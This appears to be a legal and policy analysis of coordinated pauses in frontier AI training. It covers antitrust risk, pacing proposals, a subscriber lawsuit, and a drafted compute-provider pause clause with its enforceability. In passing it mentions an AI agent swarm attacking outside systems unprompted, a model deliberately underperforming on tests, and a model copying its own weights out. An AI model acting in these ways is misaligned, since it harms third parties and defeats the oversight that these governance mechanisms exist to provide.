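| Pausing requirement | Whatever the law specifies | Whatever the law specifies, perhaps through a regulator | When the developer meets the legal conditions |

Only public pressure supports voluntary pausing. A pausing agreement is firmer, but it relies on developers to report their own failed tests to competitors, and developers might look for a lenient tester. A shared auditor could apply the same tests to every developer and report any failures to the others.

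Any binding agreement to pause could leave a developer paying for idle chips because a competitor's model had failed. A developer that had fallen behind might even welcome its own model failing, if that made the leaders pause.

### Why a joint pause can be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against anticompetitive agreements, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, condemning them without considering their justification.

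A pausing agreement could count as a restriction on output because the developers would agree to curtail the research, development and supply of their models. Felstead sees a "considerable risk" that a court would apply the *per se* rule. The developers might then be unable to argue in their defence that the pause had made people safer.

Courts sometimes weigh an agreement's effects on competition, under the "rule of reason", instead of treating it as automatically illegal. The Supreme Court did this in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, because teams must agree on some rules before they can play at all. Developers could argue that advanced AI also needs common rules. Felstead thinks that a shared auditor with independent, objective tests would give them at least a plausible case. But AI companies already sell their models without any agreement to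 pause, which weakens the comparison. The NCAA also lost its case, even under the more lenient test.

Hiring the auditor through separate contracts does not remove the antitrust risk, because each developer would still have promised to stop when a competitor's model failed, and one company's failure would therefore reduce another's output. A developer that decides on its own to pause faces little risk, since Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. If the law requires the pause, developers that comply do not violate antitrust law.

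OpenAI's charter shows how a voluntary promise can turn into an agreement. The company says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and assist it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. Felstead concludes that carrying out the promise could raise antitrust problems, depending on the details.

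The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust cases. Private plaintiffs can generally recover three times their losses. If a joint pause reduced the value of a subscription by $1 a month for 10 million customers over six months, the customers would lose $60 million and the developers could owe them $180 million.

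Other forms of cooperation are safer. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, and Felstead expects courts to uphold most joint testing and sharing of incident reports. A notice that a model has failed a test is riskier, because competitors could learn from it that the model exists and will probably be released late. An auditor could reduce this risk by describing only the dangerous capability and what the other developers must do about it.

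### One provider, several rival developers

Suppose a compute provider rents chips to three leading developers. Each contract requires a training run to stop at 10^26 FLOP until an outside evaluator approves it. The developers have made no promises to one another. Courts generally apply the rule of reason to agreements between a supplier and its customer.

The closest parallel in Felstead's analysis is the shared auditor, which causes trouble when it makes one company's output depend on a rival's test results. The same problem would arise here if the evaluator's objection to one developer's run required the other two to stop as well, and the provider could enforce that commitment by shutting off their compute. A clause that stops only the developer whose run drew the objection avoids this dependence.

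Identical wording is weak evidence of collusion by itself, since suppliers often use standard terms. The legal risk grows if the provider passes assurances between its customers, for example by telling one developer that the others will sign if it does. American lawyers call such an arrangement a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that Toys "R" Us had organised one among toy makers, which agreed to limit their sales to discount warehouse clubs on the understanding that their competitors would do the same. A developer asked to accept a pause clause would want to know whether its rivals had accepted it, and the provider would have to be very careful about answering.

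A pause clause raises a further problem if the provider also trains its own models. SpaceX and Google both supply Anthropic and compete with it, so a clause that let either of them stop Anthropic's training would be an agreement between competitors, regardless of what other customers signed. They could argue that the clause was a minor part of a genuine deal to supply compute. Under guidelines they used until 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC applied the rule of reason to restrictions that were reasonably related to a productive collaboration and reasonably necessary to achieve its benefits. A pause clause is related to the supply of compute, but it is harder to argue that it is necessary, because providers have rented out chips for years without one.

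A provider would be safest adopting the clause as its own policy, for its own reasons, such as security or legal liability. It would negotiate with each customer separately and have the evaluator judge each run individually. This would give up much of what coordinated pausing was meant to achieve, because a developer that paused could not count on its rivals pausing too. Publishing the policy would at least show each developer what the provider was asking of the others.

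### The first pacing essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

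Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had. He did not propose halting training. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing in a way that is closer to a pause clause, as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability.

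Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, then developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

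Embedded evaluators are outside experts with ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

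The evaluators could supply much of the information needed to apply a pause clause, including planned runs, test results and whether training has stopped. No company has promised to pause when an evaluator reports a problem at another company, so the evaluators raise fewer antitrust concerns than the shared auditor but cannot stop a run. An evaluator that worked inside two rivals would also have to keep each one's plans from the other, or it could pass them information that competitors should not exchange.

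On 29 September, six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed a voluntary White House accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of Microsoft and several other companies attended the White House meeting but did not sign. The accord calls for each developer to have internal controls, a team to check them, an external evaluator and oversight by an independent committee of its board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method.

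The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Although the president unveiled the accord, it is not legally enforceable, so it would not give a joint pause the protection that a legal requirement would.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly supported Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. Six days later, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, in a federal court in California. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable, according to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

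The plaintiffs date the start of the coordination to July, when senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. According to Hindustan Times' *Violates antitrust laws*, they object that the companies took a "shortcut" by agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object if a company slows down by itself for safety reasons. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also accept that the companies may ask Congress, the White House or government agencies for regulation. The plaintiffs' position is close to that of Felstead, who considers individual pauses and legally required ones safe.

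The plaintiffs will probably find it hardest to prove that there was an agreement. Four executives said publicly that pacing was a good idea, but none of their reported statements specified how much to slow down, when to start or what the penalty would be for carrying on. Outlook India reports that Musk did not expect research to slow, though he thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. An agreement to withhold them could still count as a restriction on output, and it would affect subscribers more directly than a delayed training run would.

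The plaintiffs can also cite what the companies did next. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic delayed its next large run from November to January. But the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar conduct by competitors does not prove a conspiracy, and each company has given its own safety reasons. Private messages in which one company made its pause conditional on another's would be much stronger evidence.

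### A waiver or official guidance

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem in the September essay, where he asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted by Huamani. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal requirements but did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work.

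A waiver for conversations would let developers compare test results and perhaps discuss the terms of a pause, but it would not clearly protect the pause itself. A bill that the Law Reform Institute drafted in 2025, which Felstead favours, has the same gap. The bill would exempt companies that share information or assistance to deal with risks from frontier models. This would probably protect a developer that warned its rivals about a dangerous capability, but the rivals could still face a lawsuit if they had agreed to stop training when they got the warning.

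Felstead suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already requires courts to judge many joint research projects under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of a project can also limit any damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses. In the subscription example, they would owe $60 million instead of $180 million. The Act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products, so it may not cover a pause. Felstead would add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to defined safety triggers and follow a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. A well-drafted pause clause would have most of these features.

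Felstead's other option is for regulators to publish guidance on how they would judge cooperation on safety. Guidance is quicker than legislation and easier to correct, whereas an exemption might shelter agreements that mainly protect profits. The old guidelines included safe zones, such as one for collaborators with a combined market share of 20% or less, though Felstead doubts that these would help the leading AI companies. A company can also ask the Justice Department how it would respond to a proposed plan. A provider could do this before offering a pause clause to rival developers.

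However, guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers who sued in September. A Justice Department letter might help the companies defend themselves, but only Congress could take away the subscribers' right to sue.

### OpenAI's proposed limit

On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argued that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they no longer understood it. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model does.

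OpenAI said that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Coordinated pausing is meant to solve this problem.

To set the thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for shared measures of progress eight days earlier, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then:

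perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

A model that gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity is better.

The scores are hard to compare between companies, as Pachocki acknowledged, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of 1/8. If one model treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 8. If the other splits it into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, although both predicted the word equally well. Developers could avoid this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they would also have to use the same test text. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's published figures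 use its own internal code as the text, so outsiders cannot check them. An embedded evaluator could run a common test inside each company and keep the text secret.

Amodei has welcomed OpenAI's measure as a step towards a common standard for measuring capability, Diario TI reports. But Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Reinforcement learning could create a similar gap in a limit on training, because it can make a model much better at difficult tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer close to the limit could keep adding capability that way.

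A compute threshold would catch some of what perplexity misses, provided it included compute used for reinforcement learning, as California's law does. Providers also cannot calculate a model's perplexity from their own records, so perplexity would work better as part of the evaluator's review than as the trigger for it.

Diario TI says that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. The proposal relies on standards agreed between companies and gives governments no particular role. If the companies turned the proposal into a binding limit, it would closely resemble a pausing agreement, the kind of agreement with the greatest antitrust risk. Agreeing only on how to measure perplexity would carry much less risk, because each company would remain free to decide when to stop.

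### Amodei's proposal for a law

Hours before OpenAI published its proposal, Amodei argued for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. But he wanted the law to require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and limits on the pace of frontier development.

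Under some of these rules, government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block training as well as release if the risk was unacceptable, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to help build the next one, except for safety work. An agency could extend this period.

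The waiting period limits what a developer does with a model, so it would not necessarily leave any chips idle. In 60 to 90 days, the example cluster of 100,000 chips could perform about 2 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP on a run that people had designed without the new model's help. A compute provider would struggle to enforce this rule because it could not tell from its records which model had helped with the research.

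Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute. A developer that crossed a threshold without matching improvements in safety could not continue. He proposed no values for the thresholds and would leave a qualified agency to set them. Once the rules were law, companies could all follow them without breaking antitrust law, but agreeing among themselves to follow the same rules before Congress acted would risk an antitrust violation.

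### Protecting the leaders, or asking too little of them

Some critics think the proposals would mainly protect the companies already leading the field. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that regulation would rely on safety organisations with close financial and personal ties to Anthropic. It overstates this by calling them directly controlled by Anthropic and its circle, since government agencies could do the testing or license others to do it. But few groups have the skills to evaluate a frontier model, and many of their staff know one another. An ownership ban like the one for laboratories that test chips bound for China would address shareholdings, but not funding or personal ties.

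Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also expects large companies with many lawyers to write the rules and shut others out. Amodei's law would partly address this by exempting smaller companies, but a newcomer approaching the frontier would face the full cost of compliance with less money to pay for it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (2026) reports that China Daily made a similar complaint about countries, comparing the plan to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

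A private agreement is more open to the charge of protecting incumbents than a law is. The companies that signed it could choose a threshold that suited their own training schedules, and a newcomer would have no vote and no regulator to appeal to. This is one reason antitrust courts are suspicious of such agreements even when their stated purpose is good.

Others think the promises are too weak. thezvi supports risk reports and outside tests but thinks little would make companies act on the results. He expects a developer could easily write a report that satisfies the law but reveals little, and notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another of its own. Amodei has described Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company can drop them at any time, whereas an enforceable contract would at least give someone else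 a right to object.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The ban would avoid the antitrust problems of a private agreement, but President Trump, who in September rejected the idea of a slowdown, could veto it.

Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the new Congress will have at least 250 Democrats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a bill backed by every Democrat could still need up to 40 Republicans in the House and would need 11 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks narrower measures have a better chance, including one that would make companies protect their model weights from Chinese theft before they train more powerful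 models. Such a law would require companies to pause that training until their security improved.

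## A model clause, and whether a court would enforce it

Until a law requires pauses in training, a developer and its compute provider could agree to them by contract. An English or American court would probably enforce a developer's specific promise not to continue a training run. It would be less likely to award much money for a breach, because the provider loses little when training continues. If both companies wanted to drop the clause, only a third party with rights of its own could stop them.

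### The clause

The example clause below is for the cluster of 100,000 chips. The "evaluator" is an independent testing organisation that signs the contract. The day counts are illustrative, and lawyers would have to adapt the wording to the law that governs the contract.

1. A model's total includes every operation that goes into training it, at any stage and on any company's chips, plus the total of any earlier model whose weights it started from. Work on the rented chips counts as training unless the developer's records show otherwise.
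2. The developer notifies the evaluator and the provider 60 days before starting a run that it expects to pass 10^26 FLOP, and again within 24 hours of passing that total. It also notifies them within 24 hours if its own tests find an ability on the attached list of dangerous abilities.
3. After either of the last two notices, the evaluator may test the model and inspect the training records. It applies the attached tests and gives a written decision within 45 days. No model may pass 3 × 10^26 FLOP without its approval.
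4. If the evaluator refuses approval, or the total reaches 3 × 10^26 FLOP without a decision, the developer stops at the next saved checkpoint, and within 24 hours at the latest. Until the evaluator approves, the developer will not update the model's weights on any chips or let anyone else do so, except for safety work that the evaluator permits. It may keep using the rented chips to serve customers with models it has already released.
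5. Training may resume when the evaluator confirms in writing that the model passes the tests it failed, or that the developer has installed the safeguards listed in the decision. The evaluator answers each request within ten days. If it misses any deadline, a named substitute decides within seven days. Each approval sets the total up to which training may continue.
6. If the developer does not stop, the provider suspends its training jobs within 24 hours of the evaluator's written instruction. The provider is not liable for following the instruction in good faith.
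7. A developer that trains in breach of this clause pays $6 million a day. The provider or the evaluator may also ask a court or arbitrator to stop the training. The pause stays in force during any dispute.
8. The evaluator may enforce this clause. No amendment, waiver or transfer of the contract takes effect without its written consent.

The cluster passes 10^26 FLOP after about 29 days, so the evaluator's decision is due around day 75. If the evaluator is late, the substitute has about 12 days before the run reaches 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is enough time to decide. The extra 24 hours for saving a checkpoint let the run exceed the limit by only about 1%, and the developer loses almost no work by stopping there.

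### Dividing the cost of a pause

At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the rent for a 30-day pause is:

100,000 chips × 24 hours × 30 days × $2.50 = $180 million

By the time the run reaches 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the developer has already paid about $520 million in rent, so the pause adds roughly a third. The companies could divide it in several ways, including these:

| Arrangement | Developer pays | Provider gives up |
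|---|---|---|
| Full rent | $180 million | Nothing |
| Equal split | $90 million | $90 million |
| Full rent for chips in use and half for idle ones, if 60% are in use | $144 million | $36 million |

Making the developer pay full rent during a pause removes the provider's main financial reason to resist one, but it gives the developer a reason to delay its notices. Splitting the rent equally makes honest reporting cheaper for the developer, but enforcing the clause would then cost the provider $90 million, so it might overlook a late report. Charging by use is probably the best compromise for a developer with plenty of customers, because it can earn money from the chips during the pause. Under any arrangement, a developer that reported late should pay the full rent.

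### How a developer could outgrow or avoid the threshold

A fixed FLOP threshold weakens as algorithms improve. Suppose developers need half as much compute each year as the year before to reach a given level of ability. A model as capable as one that takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP today would need 1.5 × 10^26 after a year and about 9 × 10^24 after five. The example cluster could then train it in less than three days, without reaching even the threshold for notice. For this reason, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends a mechanism for updating any threshold.

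A promise to agree on new thresholds later would be a poor way to update them. In *Joseph Martin, Jr., Delicatessen v. Schumacher* (1981), New York's highest court refused to enforce a lease renewal at a rent "to be agreed upon" because the lease gave no way to work out the figure. English courts take a similar view of agreements to agree. The contract could instead let the evaluator lower both thresholds by up to half once a year, after hearing from the developer.

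A developer could also get around a threshold by continuing to train after the main run. It could stop pre-training at 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP, call the result a finished model, and then use another 2.9 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning for a "new" one. Paragraph 1 of the clause counts the old model's compute toward the new one, for a total of 5.8 × 10^26. California's vetoed SB 1047 instead had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the final bill also covered any model made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, at a cost of more than $10 million. The example cluster could do that much training in about nine days.

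Under inheritance alone, even a minor update to a model that has passed the limit would need a new review, so each approval in the clause sets a new total. For example, the evaluator could approve a model up to 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and the developer could make small improvements without another review until the model reached that total.

Linked runs are harder to detect when no weights pass between them. A developer could combine several smaller models into one system, or train a small model on the answers of a large one. The clause could add up the training compute of all the models that the developer plans to offer as a single system. For a model trained on another's answers, it could count the compute used to produce those answers, as the EU's AI Act does for synthetic data. Neither rule would cover a developer that gets better results from a finished model by using more compute on each answer.

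The clause uses a FLOP threshold to set the latest date for a review and capability tests to decide its outcome. The tests, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended network without help, measure the danger more directly than the compute total does. The contract keeps the threshold because the developer can't know the test results when it plans the run, and a half-trained model may look harmless until later training brings out what it can do. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test. The duty to report dangerous abilities covers models that become dangerous early, though it depends on the developer's honesty.

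### Damages for a provider that has lost little

Courts normally award damages for breach of contract to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had performed. A provider that is still receiving its rent may struggle to prove more than a small loss. New York courts also require reasonable certainty about the amount. In *Kenford v. County of Erie* (1986), the state's highest court rejected a claim for 20 years of lost profits from running a stadium that the county never built. A claim that an unreviewed model might one day damage the provider's reputation would be at least as speculative.

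Many compute contracts also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, but that exclusion doesn't always defeat a claim. Steptoe, a law firm, describes a New York case in which an appeals court let a property owner recover a fall in the property's market value despite such a waiver, because that value was "the very essence of the contract". The companies could likewise state in their contract that outside review is a central purpose, though the provider would still have to put a price on the missing review.

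English courts can also award damages in place of an injunction. In *Wrotham Park* (1974), a judge declined to order the demolition of houses that a builder had put up in breach of a restriction on the land, and instead awarded the injured party 5% of the builder's expected profit as a reasonable price for lifting the restriction. If continuing a run through a pause were worth $1 billion to a developer, 5% would be $50 million. In *One Step v Morris-Garner* (2018), the UK Supreme Court distinguished such damages from ordinary damages for breach, and limited the use of a hypothetical release fee to measure ordinary damages. A provider that sued only after the run had finished would therefore usually have to prove its own loss.

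### A payment fixed in advance

Liquidated damages are a sum that the contract fixes in advance as compensation for a breach, so the injured party doesn't have to prove its exact loss. But courts refuse to enforce a sum that they consider a penalty. *Liquidated Damages Provisions* (Rosenberg, Lycoyannis and Kezunovic, 2023) quotes New York's test, under which the sum must bear "a reasonable proportion to the probable loss" and the actual loss must be hard to estimate. The party trying to avoid payment has the burden of proof.

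The test comes from the New York Court of Appeals' decision in *Truck Rent-A-Center, Inc. v. Puritan Farms 2nd, Inc.* (1977). A customer leasing milk-delivery trucks had agreed to pay half the remaining rent if it broke the lease, and the court enforced the term. A provider shouldn't simply copy that term. With four years left on the example cluster's lease, half the remaining rent would be about $4.4 billion, which would be hard to defend as compensation for a week of unapproved training by a customer that was still paying.

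A New York court could refuse to enforce even $6 million a day if the provider can't explain what loss it expected. The provider could cite the cost of an investigation, higher insurance premiums and possible lawsuits. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that courts might treat large amounts of training compute as evidence that harm was foreseeable. If a model whose review was skipped injured someone, the victim might use that argument against a provider that had knowingly let the run continue. The provider therefore has a financial stake in the review, and the size of its risk is hard to estimate, which helps meet the second half of the test.

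English law is more favourable to the clause. In *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), El Makdessi had sold a controlling stake in an advertising group and promised not to compete with it. He broke the promise and, under the contract, lost the last two instalments of the price. The UK Supreme Court upheld that term, holding that a remedy for breach is a penalty only if it is "out of all proportion" to the other party's legitimate interest in performance, which can go beyond compensation for financial loss. In a companion case, the court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park, partly because the charge helped keep spaces available for shoppers.

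Preventing an unreviewed run from continuing could well be a legitimate interest too. The law firm Clifford Chance (2015) points out that the majority also presumed well-advised parties of similar bargaining power to be the best judges of what is legitimate. A leading developer and a large cloud company would fit that description.

The UK Supreme Court also confined the penalty rule to remedies for breach, so the rule does not apply to the price itself. The provider could charge $2.50 per chip-hour for approved work and $5.00 for unapproved training, which would also cost the developer an extra $6 million a day. But unapproved training would then look like a service the developer may buy, and the provider would struggle to persuade a judge to forbid it. The provider could instead take a deposit that the developer forfeits if it breaks the clause, but the penalty rule can apply to deposits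 too.

A rich developer might also decide that $6 million a day is worth paying. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $90 million a day. The clause therefore needs an order to stop as well as a fixed payment.

### An order to stop

English and American courts are more willing to forbid an act than to compel someone to carry out a complicated task. The classic case is *Lumley v Wagner* (1852). The singer Johanna Wagner had agreed to perform only at Benjamin Lumley's London theatre for three months, but a rival theatre offered her more money. The court would not force her to sing for Lumley, but it ordered her not to sing anywhere else.

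The opposite problem arose in *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997). A supermarket chain closed a loss-making shop despite a promise to keep it open, and Britain's highest court refused to order the chain to reopen it. Such an order would have forced the company to trade at a loss under threat of punishment, and might have brought the parties back to court repeatedly to argue over whether it was running the shop properly. Lord Hoffmann's opinion, reproduced in Estates Gazette, quotes a judge's 1955 remark that no authority supported ordering anyone to carry on a business.

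The clause forbids the developer to update the model's weights. An inspector can check this from training records and saved checkpoints, and a developer that disobeyed a court's order would risk punishment for contempt. A promise to "make the model safe" would raise the same problem as the supermarket case, because a judge would have to supervise months of research. In England, a judge will usually enforce a clear promise not to do something. American judges also consider whether money would be an adequate remedy, how an order would affect each side, and the public interest. The provider's loss is hard to price, which weakens its claim for damages but would help it obtain an order. The contract should state that the daily payment doesn't buy a right to continue, because Parler weakened its request for an injunction by admitting that money could repair much of the harm.

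If the provider wrongly stopped a developer's training, the developer could also ask a court for an order. Courts seldom compel a company to supply ordinary goods, because the customer can buy them elsewhere. But in *Sky Petroleum v VIP Petroleum* (1974), during an oil shortage, an English judge barred a supplier from withholding petrol from a customer that had no other source. A developer that couldn't find another 100,000 linked chips could make the same argument.

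The singer's case led to a second lawsuit, *Lumley v Gye* (1853), against the owner of the rival theatre. It established that someone who persuades a person to break a contract can be liable to the other party. American law has a similar rule. A second cloud company that knew about a pause and offered the developer chips to continue the run could therefore face a claim, even though it never signed the contract containing the clause. The evaluator could strengthen that claim by notifying the developer's other providers of the pause, if the contract permits this.

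### Discretion and vague tests

The evaluator has to use judgement, but courts limit how. In *Dalton v. Educational Testing Service* (1995), a student's score on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, had risen by 410 points, and the testing company suspected that someone else had sat the exam. New York's highest court found that the company had broken its contract by failing to consider the student's evidence in good faith. It ordered the company to consider the evidence but did not order it to release the score. A developer with a similar complaint against an evaluator might win a fresh review but not permission to resume training.

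The UK Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), which concerned an engineer who had disappeared from a tanker. BP had refused to pay his widow a death benefit after concluding that he had killed himself. The court ruled that BP needed stronger evidence for such a conclusion. An evaluator should therefore record the tests it ran, the developer's reply and the reasons for its own decision.

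Elon Musk's test for taking chips back from Anthropic, whether its AI takes "actions that harm humanity", would be much harder for a judge to apply. It doesn't specify how serious the harm must be, or whether harm includes lost jobs or a fraud that a customer committed with the model's help. English and American courts try to find a workable meaning in a commercial contract, but they will not invent the terms. If SpaceX cut Anthropic off under such a term, it could have to pay damages for wrongful suspension. A contract could replace the phrase with specific events, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside computer, and let the evaluator decide whether one has happened.

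### Arbitration and its speed

The companies could send disputes to arbitration, in which private decision-makers take the place of a judge. Arbitration would keep test results out of public court files and let the companies help choose someone who understands AI training. Most countries enforce foreign arbitration awards. Under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules, an emergency arbitrator normally has 15 days after receiving the file to make an order.

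The example cluster could perform about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 15 days. If training could continue during the dispute, the developer might nearly finish the run before losing the case. The clause therefore keeps the pause in force, which could cost up to $90 million in rent over those 15 days. Arbitrators can't punish anyone for contempt, so the contract should also let any party go straight to court for an urgent order.

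*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that courts work too slowly, and too long after the event, to control AI agents. It proposes software that checks legal terms as an agent acts. The system isn't designed for training runs, but software of this kind could check a term based on a FLOP count.

### When both companies want to drop the clause

If the provider and the developer were the only parties, they could agree to delete the clause even if the contract forbade amendments. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in 1919 that "those who make a contract, may unmake it." The two companies could also ignore a breach. A member of the public who feared the model generally couldn't sue, because the companies had promised that person nothing.

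An outsider named in the contract, such as the evaluator, is in a better position. Under England's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, someone who hasn't signed a contract can enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it. Once the outsider has told the party bound by the term that they accept it, the companies generally can't remove it without the outsider's consent, unless the contract provides otherwise. US courts can protect an "intended beneficiary" in much the same way, but companies may dispute whether they intended to give the outsider a right to sue. It is safer for the evaluator to sign the contract and promise to carry out reviews in exchange for the companies' promises.

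Even then, the companies could let their contract end and sign a new one without the clause. To prevent this, the developer should make the same promises to the evaluator in a separate agreement that binds it for a fixed period, whichever provider it uses. The provider could also promise the evaluator that, during that period, it will not supply the developer with chips for large runs on weaker terms.

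The evaluator would need money to sue a far richer company, so the developer could pay at the start into a legal fund controlled by a trustee. A breach would cause the evaluator no financial loss, so an injunction would be its most useful remedy. If the evaluator alone could veto changes that weaken the clause, the companies might put pressure on it, for example by offering it other work. The contract could therefore require a second consent to such changes, from an insurer or a government customer. Rival developers would be a bad choice for this role because of competition law.

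### New owners, insolvency and lenders

A pause clause also has to remain binding after a change of owner. Where a takeover needs the provider's consent, the provider could require the buyer to accept the clause in writing. Mayer Brown explains that the provider's power depends on how the consent requirement is worded. If the provider may not unreasonably withhold consent, the buyer can challenge a refusal, but if consent is in the provider's "sole discretion", the provider can ask for concessions. Some contracts also make all remaining committed spending due at once after a takeover without consent, which would give a buyer a strong reason to ask first.

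If the developer goes bankrupt in the United States, an automatic stay generally prevents suppliers from ending the developer's contracts or seizing its property without the court's permission. The developer may also reject the compute contract, which leaves the provider with a claim for money that it may never recover in full. English law also restricts a supplier's right to end a contract just because its customer has become insolvent. Someone could buy the half-trained model in the insolvency and continue the run elsewhere. The evaluator should ask the court to make acceptance of the pause a condition of any sale, though the court might put the creditors first.

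A lender that takes over the provider's chips may not be bound by the provider's promises. Before lending, it could sign a short agreement with the evaluator to respect the clause and to require anyone who buys the chips to do the same.

### When a government objects: Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government can make a contractual limit very expensive for a supplier to keep. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over limits on how the US military could use Claude. Anthropic was restricting its customer, as a compute supplier would under a pause clause, though its customer was a government.

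The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the background. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy barred the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were "purely contractual", because Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude or block a forbidden use by technical means. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

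On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon then designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

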